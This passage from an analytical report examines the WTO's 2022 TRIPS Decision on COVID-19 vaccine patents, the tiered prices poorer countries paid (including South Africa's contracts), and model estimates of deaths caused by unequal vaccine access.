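Now suppose Coastland has to build the factory first. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told the June 2022 conference that raising the money, buying equipment and setting up a plant would take two and a half to three years. A factory started that month would open between December 2024 and June 2025. It could export freely for at most two and a half years, until the Decision expired in June 2027. The old limit would then return, and much of the plant would stand idle unless Coastland switched to Article 31bis, so few investors would find the project attractive.

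### No reported use

Countries that use the Decision must inform the WTO's TRIPS Council. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reported in November 2024 that no member had done so (*Matrix of Key Issues in the WTO TRIPS Council*, 2024). The table for such communications in the WTO secretariat's April 2026 report has no entries for any year up to the end of 2025.

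No member appears to have used the Decision, although the empty table does not quite prove this, because members often neglect their reporting duties. The same report counts 59 members, excluding least developed countries, that had notified no change in their intellectual property laws for about ten years. But a government could hardly hide a factory making a patented vaccine for export.

This is unsurprising, since supply had overtaken demand by the time members adopted the decision. Goyal had also predicted at the conference that the decision would not lead to any new vaccine factories.

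Poorer countries still had trouble getting tests and treatments. The Decision gave members six months to decide whether to include these too. The record of Ireland's parliament, Oireachtas (2022), describes this deadline as a compromise between members who could not agree in June.

WTO members missed the deadline of 17 December 2022. Some, including the United States, wanted to complete internal reviews first. WTTL's *WTO Delaying Decisions for MC13* reports that those reviews ended in the second half of October 2023 without any progress at the WTO. A group of developing countries then submitted a draft decision to the WTO's General Council, where Indonesia's delegate said, "We cannot apologize to the dead".

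By February 2024 the talks had failed, and KEI's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP* called them "a damp squib". Ministers met in Abu Dhabi soon afterwards and also failed to agree, according to *Extension of COVID-19 vaccine waiver uncertain after WTO conference* (Hockley, 2024).

The Decision leaves out pills, for which permission to use the patent matters much more than for vaccines. KEI thought that extending it to treatments might be much more valuable than the original text, because treatments were in short supply and easier to get approved by regulators.

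WTO members did not revive the question at their next ministerial conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) had reported that members could not agree to put any TRIPS issue forward for decision. The conference produced no outcomes with legal effects (Council of the EU, 2026).

Ministers in Yaoundé failed to renew a long-standing moratorium that had protected members from "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS. In such a complaint, a country argues that another member's policy has deprived it of an expected benefit without breaking any rule. WTO rules on trade in goods allow these complaints, but members had agreed not to bring them under TRIPS and had renewed that promise at the Abu Dhabi conference. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that such complaints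 remain inadmissible under TRIPS until members agree on rules for them, but the United States and Switzerland have long taken the opposite view.

The 2022 Decision separately bans non-violation complaints against countries that use it. This clause added little in 2022, when the general promise was still in force. After Yaoundé, it gave countries making COVID-19 vaccine under the Decision a protection that an ordinary compulsory licence might not have given them.

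The General Council can extend the Decision beyond 17 June 2027, but it must consider the "exceptional circumstances" of the pandemic when doing so. An extension will be hard to justify because nobody used the Decision while those circumstances lasted.

### Would a full waiver have produced more vaccine?

The original proposal might have worked even though the 2022 Decision failed. That depends on whether patents were holding back production, whether manufacturers could have started making vaccines once patents were waived, and whether the waiver would have come in time.

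Supporters of the waiver argued that companies had refused to share technology the world needed, according to KnowledgeGov, a blog on the governance of knowledge. Compulsory licences already existed, but Amnesty International objects in *COVID-19 WTO ministerial decision on TRIPS agreement fails to set rules* that they work country by country and product by product. This is a problem when one vaccine involves patents held by several owners, some covering ingredients or equipment. A waiver would have let a government deal with all of them at once.

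Opponents could point out that governments had hardly used the powers they already had. In June 2022 no developing country was making a COVID-19 vaccine under a compulsory licence. Nobody had copied AstraZeneca's vaccine in Argentina or Brazil, where it was not patented. Nobody had copied Moderna's vaccine anywhere, despite the company's promise about its patents. In European Pharmaceutical Review's *Breaking news WTO waives intellectual property rights for COVID-19 vaccines*, Thomas Cueni of the drug makers' federation accused the waiver's supporters of disregarding the evidence.

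The unused powers are weaker evidence than they seem, because governments that consider compulsory licences face strong American and European pressure, according to KEI. A waiver adopted by the whole WTO would have given them political cover as well as legal permission. But pressure can't explain why nobody copied AstraZeneca's vaccine, which had no local patent, so the opponents have the stronger argument for that vaccine at least.

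Lack of know-how was a larger obstacle than patents. Cooper and colleagues, in their evaluation of COVAX, point out that manufacturers free to use the patents would seldom be able to make a vaccine without technology transfer. Rutschman criticises the 2022 Decision for leaving out trade secrets and the practical knowledge that manufacturers need.

The original proposal did cover trade secrets, but it would have helped less than its supporters hoped. It would have freed governments from their duty to protect trade secrets without obliging any company to reveal them. South Africa's regulator could perhaps have passed on what was in a company's application for approval, but it could not have made Moderna's engineers in Massachusetts explain their process. Only the American government could have pressed Moderna to do that, and it did not need a WTO waiver to do so.

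Supporters also had to show that other manufacturers were ready, which was easier for vaccines like AstraZeneca's than for mRNA vaccines. Biolyse, the best example of a firm seeking permission, had a customer. But it proposed to make the vaccine without Johnson & Johnson's help, and nobody found out whether it could.

Timing is the biggest weakness in the case for the waiver. In 2022 KEI, which supported a broad waiver, estimated that bringing a new version of a vaccine to market would take two to three years under optimistic assumptions. If the WTO had accepted the proposal on the day it arrived, those vaccines would have appeared between October 2022 and October 2023, after the shortage had ended. Approval might have been somewhat quicker in 2021, while regulators were still granting emergency authorisations freely, but Bio-Manguinhos had needed about seven months even with AstraZeneca's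 help.

Supporters can fairly reply that nobody knew in October 2020 how long the shortage would last. A waiver would have been a sensible precaution in case it lasted into 2023 or 2024, and could have helped earlier with tests and pills. Rich countries would also have lost nothing from a waiver if the companies were right that no one could copy their vaccines.

The companies argue that a waiver would have hurt the response to the next pandemic, because investors who expect governments to suspend patent rights will put less money into new vaccines. This is more plausible for the original proposal than for the 2022 Decision, because suspending all the patent rules would also have suspended the duty to pay the patent owner, which the Decision kept. However, companies did not rely on patents alone for their reward, since governments had paid for much of the research and ordered doses in advance.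 Nobody has used the Decision, so its effect on investment can't be measured.

A waiver might also have worked as a threat, by prompting companies to grant licences before governments could act without them. The dates offer only limited support for this. AstraZeneca reached its agreements with the Serum Institute and Bio-Manguinhos in June 2020, four months before the proposal. Moderna made its promise about patents six days after the proposal, which may have prompted it. Merck and Pfizer licensed their antiviral pills in the autumn of 2021, when a waiver for treatments was still under discussion, but drug companies had been licensing HIV medicines in much the same way for years. If the threat did influence companies, it led them to give up patent rights but not to share know-how, since Moderna still refused to help the scientists at Afrigen.

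## Tiered prices: what poorer countries paid

Countries that could not make vaccines had to buy them or find a donor. Drug companies customarily charge poor countries less, and during the pandemic they mostly did so for the poorest buyers. Middle-income countries did worse, and some paid more than the European Union for the same vaccine.

The world spent about 140 billion dollars on COVID-19 vaccines between 2020 and 2023, according to Immunization Economics' *Worldwide costs of COVID-19 vaccine procurement and delivery between 2020 and 2023* (2025). With 15 or 16 billion doses delivered, the average dose cost about 9 dollars. COVAX paid an average of 5.79 dollars per dose in 2021.

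### Tiers, flat prices and secret bargains

Under tiered pricing, which Pfizer used for its vaccine, a company charges buyers different prices for the same product, usually according to national income. It can then sell cheaply to countries that couldn't afford the full price and make its profit elsewhere. This works only if buyers can't resell, because otherwise a country that paid 7 dollars a dose could sell to one that would pay 20.

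A flat "not-for-profit" price is the same for every buyer and is meant only to cover costs. AstraZeneca promised to charge every buyer 4 dollars a dose for its first 3 billion doses. A flat price gives the company no reason to prefer one customer to another, but poor countries can end up paying more than they would in a low tier. Buyers also have to trust the company's account of its costs.

Prices can also differ because each buyer bargains in secret. A rich country may then pay less than a poor one because it ordered earlier, ordered more or had something else to offer. The seller can still call this tiered pricing, and a buyer that knows only its own price can't check the claim.

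### Known prices

Cooper and colleagues collected these average prices, mostly from a UNICEF database:

| US dollars per dose | COVAX | African Union | Lower-middle income | Upper-middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 6.75 (estimate) | 6.75 | 7.00 | 12.33 | 20.85 |
| Moderna | 10.00 | – | – | 28.88 | 40.00 |
| AstraZeneca | 4.00 | – | – | 4.68 | 3.23 |
| Serum Institute | 3.00 | 3.00 | – | 4.88 | 5.25 |
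| Johnson & Johnson | 7.50 | 10.00 | – | 10.00 | 9.25 |
| Sinopharm | 5.50 | – | 14.53 | 19.26 | 36.00 |
| Sinovac | – | – | 14.62 | 18.35 | – |

Most buyers never disclosed what they paid, and several of the "averages" are a single recorded price. The 40-dollar average for Moderna is one of these and is far too high to be typical. Dyer (2021), in *Covid-19: Countries are learning what others paid for vaccines*, reports that the United States was paying about 15 dollars for that vaccine and the EU 18.

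Pfizer's prices come closest to textbook tiered pricing, with high-income countries paying three times as much as COVAX on average. But the tiers overlapped, as at least one upper-middle-income country paid $18 while the EU paid $14.70.

COVAX usually got the lowest price, but not from AstraZeneca, which charged it 4 dollars when high-income countries were paying 3.23 on average.

A low price tier is of little use to a country that can't get the doses. Lower-middle-income countries paid about 14.50 dollars for China's Sinopharm vaccine, about twice the 7 dollars recorded for Pfizer's, although Pfizer's was more effective. They presumably bought what was available. Reddy and Acharya (2024), in *The Failure of COVAX*, calculate that by November 2022 high-income countries had received 60 per cent of Pfizer's deliveries and 73 per cent of Moderna's, but only 23 per cent of AstraZeneca's.

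### South Africa's AstraZeneca order

In January 2021 a South African health official, Anban Pillay, revealed that the country would pay the Serum Institute $5.25 a dose for 1.5 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. The EU was paying $2.15, which became public only because a Belgian minister had tweeted the EU's confidential price list by mistake. Winning (2021) gives a higher EU price, $3.03, which may include money paid in advance. South Africa's price was 2.4 times the lower EU figure and 1.7 times the higher one.

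Pillay said that Serum had "applied a tiered pricing system" and had put South Africa in the upper-middle-income tier, as Fortune (2021) reported. Serum's prices did rise with income, from $3 for COVAX to $5.25 for high-income buyers. But the EU bought directly from AstraZeneca, which had promised not to make a profit. South Africa had to buy from Serum because AstraZeneca had licensed Serum to supply the global South, according to *One-Sided* (2023), an analysis of the country's vaccine contracts by the South African campaign group Health Justice Initiative.

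Serum's tiers weren't consistent either. South Africa was told that 5.25 dollars was the standard global price for upper-middle-income countries (Daily Maverick (2021)), but at least one other country in that group paid 4 dollars. South Africa could also expect to get the same vaccine through the African Union for 3 dollars, so how a country bought the vaccine affected the price at least as much as its income did.

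The official explanation for the EU's lower price was that rich countries had helped pay for research. That fits some of the other prices. The EU had supported BioNTech and paid less than the United States for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, while the United States had subsidised Moderna and paid less than the EU for its vaccine. The explanation fits AstraZeneca's prices less well. Britain had supported the Oxford vaccine's development but expected to pay about 3 dollars, more than the EU. South Africans had volunteered for trials of the vaccine, but their country apparently received no discount for this.

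Uganda, a low-income country, reportedly paid more than the EU for the AstraZeneca vaccine, as South Africa did. Cooper and colleagues list only one price for a low-income country's own order from Serum, 4 dollars, and do not name the country. In May 2021 Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found that upper-middle-income countries were paying on average 25 per cent more for this vaccine than high-income ones (Engineering News' *SA paid 25% more for Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine than high-income economies* (2021)).

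South Africa would have saved only a small sum, less than 5 million dollars, at the EU's price of 2.15 dollars a dose. Because a new variant had made the vaccine look less useful there, the country passed the doses on to the African Union without using them.

### The contracts released in 2023

South Africa's larger contracts stayed secret until the Health Justice Initiative sued the government. On 17 August 2023 the High Court in Pretoria ordered the health department to hand them over (Cullinan 2023, *Court Compels South Africa to Reveal Details of its COVID-19 Vaccine Contracts*). According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2023) at Harvard, the court held that the state must disclose such records in the public interest, even in an emergency.

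| Seller | Price per dose | Paid in advance | Delivery terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | $10, with possible later reduction | $27.5 million, mostly non-refundable | "Best-case" schedule, no penalty |
| Pfizer | $10 | $40 million, half refundable | Provisional schedule, no liability for lateness |
| Serum Institute | $5.35 including freight | $8 million, the whole price | Two scheduled deliveries |
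| COVAX | $10.55 estimated; right to refuse above $21.10 | $19.2 million | No date, no penalty |

Pfizer's price was about half the high-income average, so the tiers worked in South Africa's favour there. It was still 48 per cent above the 6.75 dollars the African Union paid. (The 32.5 per cent given by Health Policy Watch is the difference as a share of the higher price.)

Health Justice Initiative and Johnson & Johnson disagree about what South Africa finally paid for the company's vaccine. Health Justice Initiative points to the contract price of 10 dollars per dose, compared with a reported 8.50 for the EU, and found no evidence of a refund. Johnson & Johnson (2023) replied that it had supplied the vaccine at its "final global price of $7.50 per dose". Both could be right about the documents they cite, because the contract let the company lower the price later under its not-for-profit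 rules and refund the difference. A refund of 2.50 dollars per dose on the 19.6 million doses South Africa received would total 49 million dollars. Payment records would settle this, but neither side has published them. The contract also denied South Africa any right to see or audit the not-for-profit rules, so the government had to rely on the company's own account of its costs. Those costs changed enough that in July 2021 Johnson & Johnson put its price at 5 dollars for the first half of the year and as much as 8 dollars by the end.

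The price per dose understates what South Africa gave up, because the country also took on most of the legal risk. It agreed to cover claims against Johnson & Johnson without limit, unless a legal ruling found wilful misconduct or a breach of manufacturing standards. Health Justice Initiative's summary mentions only the first exception, which makes the clause sound harsher than it is. Pfizer insisted that the country set up a compensation fund for people injured by the vaccine. Its contract states that the price already takes the liability terms into account, which implies that Pfizer would have charged more if it had carried the risk itself.

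Besides the waiver of export restrictions in the Johnson & Johnson contract, South Africa agreed not to sell or donate its doses abroad without the manufacturer's written consent. Johnson & Johnson promised not to withhold consent unreasonably, but Pfizer made no such promise. Health Justice Initiative treats these clauses as bullying. They also have an ordinary commercial purpose, since tiered pricing fails if buyers can resell, and the Johnson & Johnson contract states that its price assumes use in South Africa only. But that purpose doesn't justify restricting donations to countries that could not have afforded the vaccine anyway.

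The Serum contract had no resale clause, but it barred South Africa from taking "any action" that might harm Serum's intellectual property. Health Justice Initiative argues that this could rule out compulsory licences and even support for a patent waiver. South Africa kept campaigning for the waiver, so the clause evidently didn't deter it.

Both the Pfizer and the Johnson & Johnson contracts required secrecy for ten years after they ended. The health department defended the terms by saying that countries like South Africa had "limited bargaining power", because there were few manufacturers and richer buyers were hoarding doses (Medical Brief). The department is probably right, and this lack of bargaining power is also the main complaint against the contracts.

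### Why middle-income countries paid more

South Africa's income was too high for the donor-funded COVAX AMC, so it could join COVAX only by paying for itself, at an estimated price nearly twice the average COVAX went on to pay in 2021. COVAX delivered 1.3 million of the 12 million doses South Africa had ordered. A country just above the income limit thus got no donor funding and still lacked a rich country's bargaining power.

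Most such countries also bought late. The Center for Global Development found that middle-income countries made 86 per cent of their own deals in or after December 2020, once regulators had begun approving vaccines. The EU had ordered from AstraZeneca in August 2020, when the vaccine might still have failed. Some of its discount was therefore a fair reward for that risk, but nobody has published a calculation of how much.

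Secrecy made it hard to challenge a bad price. Companies justified their price differences by citing income, order size and public investment, New Frame (2021) reported. With that many reasons, a seller can defend almost any price to a buyer who doesn't know what others paid. The EU had agreed to keep its prices confidential in return for discounts. New Zealand also withheld its full contracts, arguing that publishing them would make vaccines harder to buy (Pharmac, *COVID-19 vaccine contract summary*, 2023).

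This argument has some merit, because if rich countries could see the lowest tier, they might demand it for themselves, and companies might respond by abolishing it. But a company could publish a price for each income group and refuse to bargain below it. South Africa would then have known whether $5.25 was the standard price.

### Did low prices cost COVAX its place in the queue?

Vaccine companies had an incentive to serve higher-paying customers before COVAX, but it was not a simple one, because a company that fills every order eventually collects the same total whichever customer it serves first.

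Suppose a factory can make at most 10 million doses a month, at a cost of 5 dollars each. Richland has ordered 30 million doses at 20 dollars each, and Poorland 30 million at 7. Filling both orders takes six months and brings in 810 million dollars. If both orders are certain, serving Poorland first costs the company only about 6 million dollars at 6 per cent annual interest, because Richland's larger payments arrive three months later.

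Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that whoever comes second will cancel, perhaps because the epidemic has faded or a rival vaccine has appeared. Leaving interest aside, the company's expected profits are:

| | Richland first | Poorland first |
|---|---|---|
| First order | $450 million | $60 million |
| Second order | $48 million | $360 million |
| Total | $498 million | $420 million |

The company now gains 78 million dollars by making Poorland wait. Poorland could offset that gain by paying 2.60 dollars more per dose, and would still pay less than half of Richland's price, but Richland could then raise its own offer. A flat price of 13.50 dollars would bring in the same 810 million and remove the company's reason to favour either customer, but Poorland would pay nearly twice as much for its vaccine.

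The risk of cancellation was real, since both South Africa and COVAX later tried to get out of orders. There is also some evidence that paying more brought earlier delivery. Israel acknowledged paying Pfizer and Moderna an average of $23.50 a dose to get early shipments, although it also gave Pfizer anonymised health data on its citizens. COVAX's agreement with South Africa allowed the price to include an "access/speed premium" but did not define it.

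Differences between the companies suggest the same thing. *Which roads lead to access?* (Alonso Ruiz, Bezruki et al., 2024) found that Pfizer and Moderna, whose prices varied steeply with income, prioritised high-income countries. AstraZeneca, whose prices varied much less, supplied high- and middle-income countries early without apparent preference. But this compares only three companies, which also differed in their funding, factories and early contracts. The data are also incomplete, since the UNICEF database does not identify the vaccine for about 41 per cent of deliveries.

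Other cases don't fit the explanation that low prices delayed deliveries. AstraZeneca charged COVAX more than it charged the EU, so a low price can't explain why COVAX waited for that company's doses. Serum charged COVAX less than any other supplier did and provided most of its first shipments until India halted exports. When the United States ordered Pfizer doses for poorer countries at a not-for-profit price in June 2021, deliveries began within about two months, but Pfizer had good reason to please the United States.

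Low prices probably delayed COVAX's deliveries from Pfizer and Moderna, but nobody can say by how many weeks. Agarwal and Reed's study of delivery dates can't determine that, and even the companies' order books would show only whom they served first, not why.

The COVAX AMC would also have struggled to pay more at the end of 2020, when it mattered most. The 400 million dollars it had in hand would have bought 59 million Pfizer doses at 6.75 dollars each, or 19 million at the average high-income price. By mid-2021 the fund could have afforded the extra 1.4 billion dollars needed to buy 100 million doses at the high-income price.

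EconPol Europe's *Optimize Covid-19 Vaccine Production with Time-Based Incentives* recommends paying more for doses that arrive early, because a fixed price gives a manufacturer no reason to hurry. Such a bonus could raise output if the manufacturer can speed up, but otherwise it would only have changed which buyers got doses first. Those buyers were mostly the rich countries that funded COVAX, and Reddy and Acharya point out that giving COVAX more money would have meant funding a competitor for doses.

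## Lives lost to unequal access: what the models estimate

People in poorer countries died in 2021 while waiting for vaccine, but nobody can count those deaths directly. Researchers have to compare what happened with a counterfactual, which is what a model says would have happened under a different allocation or timing of vaccines. Published figures run from about 157,000 deaths to more than 8 million, mainly because researchers have made different comparisons:

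- Comparing the real roll-out with a world without vaccines gives the number of lives that vaccination saved.
- Taking away only COVAX's doses gives the number of lives that those doses saved.
- Sharing the same doses differently gives the number of lives lost to unequal distribution.
- Adding doses, or supplying them earlier, gives the number of lives lost to scarcity and delay.

Only the comparison that holds total supply fixed isolates the effect of unequal sharing, because extra doses would have saved lives even if the allocation had stayed just as unequal.

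### How the models work

Most of the estimates come from epidemic models. The best known is by Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, at Imperial College London. They simulate each country separately:

1. They divide its people by age and by whether they are susceptible, infected or recovered.
2. They adjust how fast the virus spreads over time until the simulated deaths match the real ones. Lockdowns and people's own caution enter the model only through this speed.
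3. They put in the vaccinations the country reported, oldest people first, with an assumed effect on infection, severe illness and transmission.
4. They run the simulation again with a different roll-out, leave everything else unchanged, and subtract one death toll from the other.

For the vaccine effect in step 3, *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that two doses prevent 80 per cent of infections and halve the risk of death for people who catch the virus anyway. Together, these effects prevent 90 per cent of deaths among vaccinated people. For Delta, the more contagious variant that spread in 2021, the paper lowers the protection against infection to 60 per cent but keeps the protection against death at 90 per cent.

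### A worked example

Two hypothetical countries, one rich and one poor, have 10 million people each. The rich one has 2 million old people and the poor one has 500,000. Without a vaccine, the virus infects 40 per cent of every age group during the year, with half of the infections occurring by the end of June. It kills 5 per cent of the old people it infects and 0.1 per cent of the others it infects. For simplicity, we assume that the vaccine prevents every death but does not slow the spread.

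Manufacturers supply enough vaccine for 2.5 million people on 1 January and for another 2.5 million on 1 July. Each country gets half of the year's total and vaccinates its old people first, so the schedules differ only in when each country gets its vaccine. In the last row of the table, the whole year's supply arrives in January.

| Roll-out | Deaths in the rich country | Deaths in the poor country | Total |
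|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 43,200 | 13,800 | 57,000 |
| Rich country first | 3,000 | 8,400 | 11,400 |
| Old people in both countries first | 3,100 | 3,400 | 6,500 |
| Each batch split by population | 10,600 | 3,250 | 13,850 |
| All vaccine in January | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Serving the rich country first saves 45,600 lives compared with no vaccine. Starting with old people in both countries saves 4,900 more, though 100 more people die in the rich country. Getting all the vaccine in January saves 5,400 more than serving the rich country first.

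Splitting each batch by population is the worst of the four schedules, because young people in the poor country get doses in January while 750,000 old people in the rich one wait until July. Sharing by population would have worked better in reality, because high-income countries have only 16 per cent of the world's people and vaccinated their young adults while old people elsewhere were still waiting.

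### Sharing the same doses

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) models what would have happened in 152 countries if all doses had been pooled from the start of 2021 and divided in proportion to the number of eligible people still unvaccinated in each country. This would have prevented an estimated 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year, or 13.3 per cent of the pandemic's toll. Deaths would have fallen by 39 per cent in low-income countries and 24.7 per cent in lower-middle-income ones.

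Part of the gain comes from using fewer doses as boosters. In the model, 49.6 per cent of the world's people have had two doses by the end of 2021 with full sharing, compared with 44.4 per cent with the real roll-out.

Sharing had to start early to achieve most of this. Moore and colleagues also tested schedules in which each country started sharing only after offering two doses to everyone over 65, everyone over 40, or everyone eligible. The largest gains came from full sharing and from the over-65 rule. Few countries finished vaccinating their over-40s before the middle or end of 2021, and by then the virus had infected much of the population in many poorer countries.

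The economists Agrawal, Sood and Whaley (2023) reached a similar answer without simulating an epidemic in *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality*. They used differences in when countries began vaccinating to estimate how vaccination changed the number of deaths from all causes. They estimated that vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in 141 countries during the first eight months, and that distributing vaccine by population would have saved roughly 670,000 more.

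The same redistribution would have reduced the monetary value of the lives saved by $1.8 trillion. Economists usually value a life by how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, and people with higher incomes will pay more. In this estimate, the values range from $60,000 in Afghanistan to $9.4 million in Switzerland, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. Monetary value is a poor basis for allocating vaccine because it treats one Swiss life as equal to 157 Afghan lives.

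Even at the Swiss value, the loss of 1.8 trillion dollars corresponds to more than 190,000 deaths. The 670,000 must therefore be a net figure, equal to a larger gain in poorer countries minus at least 190,000 extra deaths in richer ones.

### More doses, or earlier ones

Watson and colleagues instead estimated how many more people would have lived if lagging countries had met the vaccination targets for 2021. In their model, they sped up these countries' roll-outs, each by a constant factor, so that every country reached the target on 8 December, a year after the first public vaccination. They did not take doses from other countries, so the results are estimates of the lives lost to too few vaccinations, not of the effect of sharing doses.

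COVAX's target was to vaccinate 20 per cent of people in the funded economies, and WHO's was 40 per cent in every country. The table gives the results for 185 countries and territories, without China:

| Income group | Deaths averted by the real roll-out | Extra if all had met the 20% target | Extra if all had met the 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,004,000 | – | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 4,230,000 | – | 51,110 |
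| Lower-middle | 7,401,000 | 75,540 | 347,500 |
| Low | 180,300 | 81,750 | 200,000 |
| World | 19,810,000 | 156,900 | 599,300 |

The figure for COVAX's target is low partly because only 41 countries missed the target, and most of the 25 low-income countries among them have young populations. But meeting the 20 per cent target would have raised the number of lives saved by vaccines in low-income countries by 45 per cent, and meeting the 40 per cent target would have more than doubled it.

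The 40 per cent result is the origin of a widely quoted figure for broken promises. In June 2022 Oxfam's *G7 broken promises on vaccines contribute to 600,000 preventable deaths* (2022) combined it with the count of undelivered donations. Low- and middle-income countries had needed another 962 million doses to reach 40 per cent, and donors still owed 1.07 billion. Oxfam concluded that the missing doses could have saved almost 600,000 lives. (Its notes say the 962 million were needed "at the end of 2022", which must be a slip for 2021.)

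For the pledged donations to have prevented 600,000 deaths, donors would have had to deliver all the doses during 2021, before many of them were due. Oxfam states this assumption in its notes. The doses would also have had to go to exactly the countries that were short of the target, in the right amounts, and arrive throughout each country's campaign. This is because Watson and colleagues modelled a faster roll-out from the start, including the months before the G7 made its main pledge in June 2021. So 600,000 is an upper limit on the deaths due to late or missing donations, and the true number was probably far smaller.

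Gozzi and colleagues report the largest percentages of preventable deaths. They modelled 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries from October 2020 to October 2021, and estimated that vaccinating people as fast as the United States did would have prevented between 54 and 94 per cent of those countries' COVID-19 deaths in that period. In Indonesia alone, it would have saved 149,000 lives.

This scenario also adds doses without taking them from other countries. Nearly half the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and manufacturers could not have supplied all of them at the American rate in 2021 without large cuts elsewhere. The percentages therefore estimate the benefit of extra doses without accounting for how many were available to share.

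In a second, more realistic scenario, Gozzi and colleagues kept each country's number of doses the same but started its campaign on 14 December 2020, when the American one began. Starting one to four months earlier would have prevented between 6 and 50 per cent of deaths. Morocco, which vaccinated widely, would have gained the most. Zambia started four months late but had so little vaccine that an earlier start would have made less difference.

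The largest figure, more than 8 million, appears in *Best Practices in Global Vaccination Roll-Out to Reduce Health Inequity* (Madani, 2026), a United Nations University brief published in October 2026. It refers to deaths averted if a global roll-out had started 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome. It is not an estimate of deaths caused by inequity, though the brief's title may suggest otherwise. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) has a matching result of 8.33 million deaths averted by the end of 2021.

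Barnsley and colleagues modelled vaccination starting 232 days earlier in every country, on 20 April 2020, with the roll-out as unequal as it actually was. No approved vaccine existed on that date, so no promise to share could have saved the 8.33 million people whom the earlier start saved in the model. Only 260,000 of them lived in low-income countries, partly because people there are younger, and partly because those countries vaccinated so few people in 2021 that repeating the same campaign earlier would have protected few of them.

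With more manufacturing and stronger health systems as well, the estimate rises to 11 million. The estimate for the earlier start alone falls to 5.76 million if governments respond to the vaccine by lifting restrictions sooner.

### What COVAX's doses achieved

Gavi (2023) published an estimate that COVAX had averted 2.7 million deaths in the 92 funded economies by the end of 2022. Imperial College did the modelling for COVAX. In *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths*, Cullinan (2023) describes the modelling as an extension of Watson and colleagues' work. Of the deaths that vaccines averted in low-income countries, COVAX's doses averted 75 per cent.

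COVAX supplied 24 per cent of the doses that the funded economies received by late 2021, but its doses accounted for only 13 per cent of the deaths that vaccines prevented there, 857,000 out of 6.5 million. Per dose, COVAX's vaccine saved fewer than half as many lives as vaccine from other sources. One reason is late delivery, as many of its doses arrived after the worst waves. COVAX also supplied more of its vaccine to countries with young populations, where any dose prevents fewer deaths.

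The 2.7 million figure is an estimate of the effect of the doses COVAX delivered, which is not quite the same as the effect of the scheme itself. Without COVAX, donors would have given some of those doses directly and some countries would have bought more for themselves, but nobody has estimated how many doses they would have received in these ways.

Imperial's estimates of 19.8 million, 599,300, 2.7 million and 8.33 million deaths all come from versions of one model, so an error in the shared assumptions would affect all four. WHO and Gavi helped fund the first version, COVAX commissioned another and CEPI paid for the study of an earlier start. The researchers say that the funders had no role in the two published papers.

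### A much lower count of lives saved

In 2025 John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues published a far lower estimate. They estimated that vaccination saved 2.5 million lives worldwide from 2020 to 2024, with a range from 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. They attributed about 1.1 million of those to the period before the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. For almost the same period, Watson and colleagues estimated 14.4 million when they fitted their model to reported COVID-19 deaths, and 19.8 million when they fitted it to excess deaths, the number of deaths above the normal level.

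Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the lives saved by vaccination without simulating an epidemic. For each age group, they multiplied the number of people vaccinated by the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, the risk of dying from it, and the protection the vaccine gave. They assumed that only 20 per cent of vaccinated people would have caught the virus before Omicron without the vaccine.

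Watson and colleagues in effect assume a much higher share. Many rich countries lifted restrictions in 2021 because their people were vaccinated. The no-vaccine simulation removes the vaccine but keeps the same relaxed behaviour, so the virus spreads quickly through an unprotected population that takes few precautions. Governments would surely have reacted, so the estimate of 19.8 million is probably too high.

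But 1.1 million looks too low. Agrawal and colleagues found that more than twice as many lives were saved in a shorter period. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that more than 1.5 million were saved in just 12 countries by mid-November 2021.

If Ioannidis and colleagues are right about the total, the estimate that COVAX's doses saved 2.7 million lives must be too high, because it exceeds their central estimate for all vaccines worldwide. That doesn't necessarily mean the inequity figures should shrink in the same proportion, which would turn Watson and colleagues' 599,300 into about 33,000.

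Estimating how many lives vaccines saved means guessing how large the epidemic would have been without them, whereas estimating how many more lives extra vaccine would have saved starts from people who did die. Watson and colleagues estimate that low-income countries had 1.09 million excess deaths from the start of the pandemic to December 2021, and that reaching 40 per cent coverage would have prevented 200,000 of them, or 18 per cent. That estimate is believable without any assumption about a world with no vaccines.

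Part of the criticism still applies. Ioannidis and colleagues assume that vaccines prevented 75 per cent of deaths before Omicron. Using that figure instead of the 90 per cent used by Gozzi and colleagues would cut the estimated direct benefit of extra doses by about a sixth.

### Which assumptions matter most

The greatest uncertainty about low-income countries is how many people died there. The total in Watson and colleagues' model is 36,520 when they fit it to officially reported COVID-19 deaths, and 1.09 million, about 30 times as many, when they fit it to excess deaths. If the reported figure were right, meeting COVAX's target could not have saved 81,750 people in these countries, because fewer than half that number would have died.

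The reported figures are certainly far too low. According to WHO, 40 per cent of the world's deaths in 2020 went unregistered. But where a country has no count of excess deaths, Watson and colleagues' model uses estimates from a statistical model by *The Economist*. For recent waves in Iraq and Sudan, their simulation could not reproduce the estimated deaths because it ran out of people to infect. Either those estimates are too high, or the virus killed a larger share of the people it infected than Watson and colleagues assume.

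The estimate of deaths that vaccine sharing would have averted also depends on the total death toll used. Moore and colleagues' figure of 1.3 million is 13.3 per cent of about 10 million deaths. Watson and colleagues put excess deaths over much the same period at 18 million, and 13.3 per cent of that would be 2.4 million.

Sharing doses saves fewer lives where populations are younger, and the models account for this by using each country's age structure. However, Watson and colleagues assume that a 70-year-old who catches the virus is equally likely to die in Malawi and in Switzerland. The risk is probably higher where oxygen and hospital beds are scarce, so they likely underestimate how many lives extra doses would have saved.

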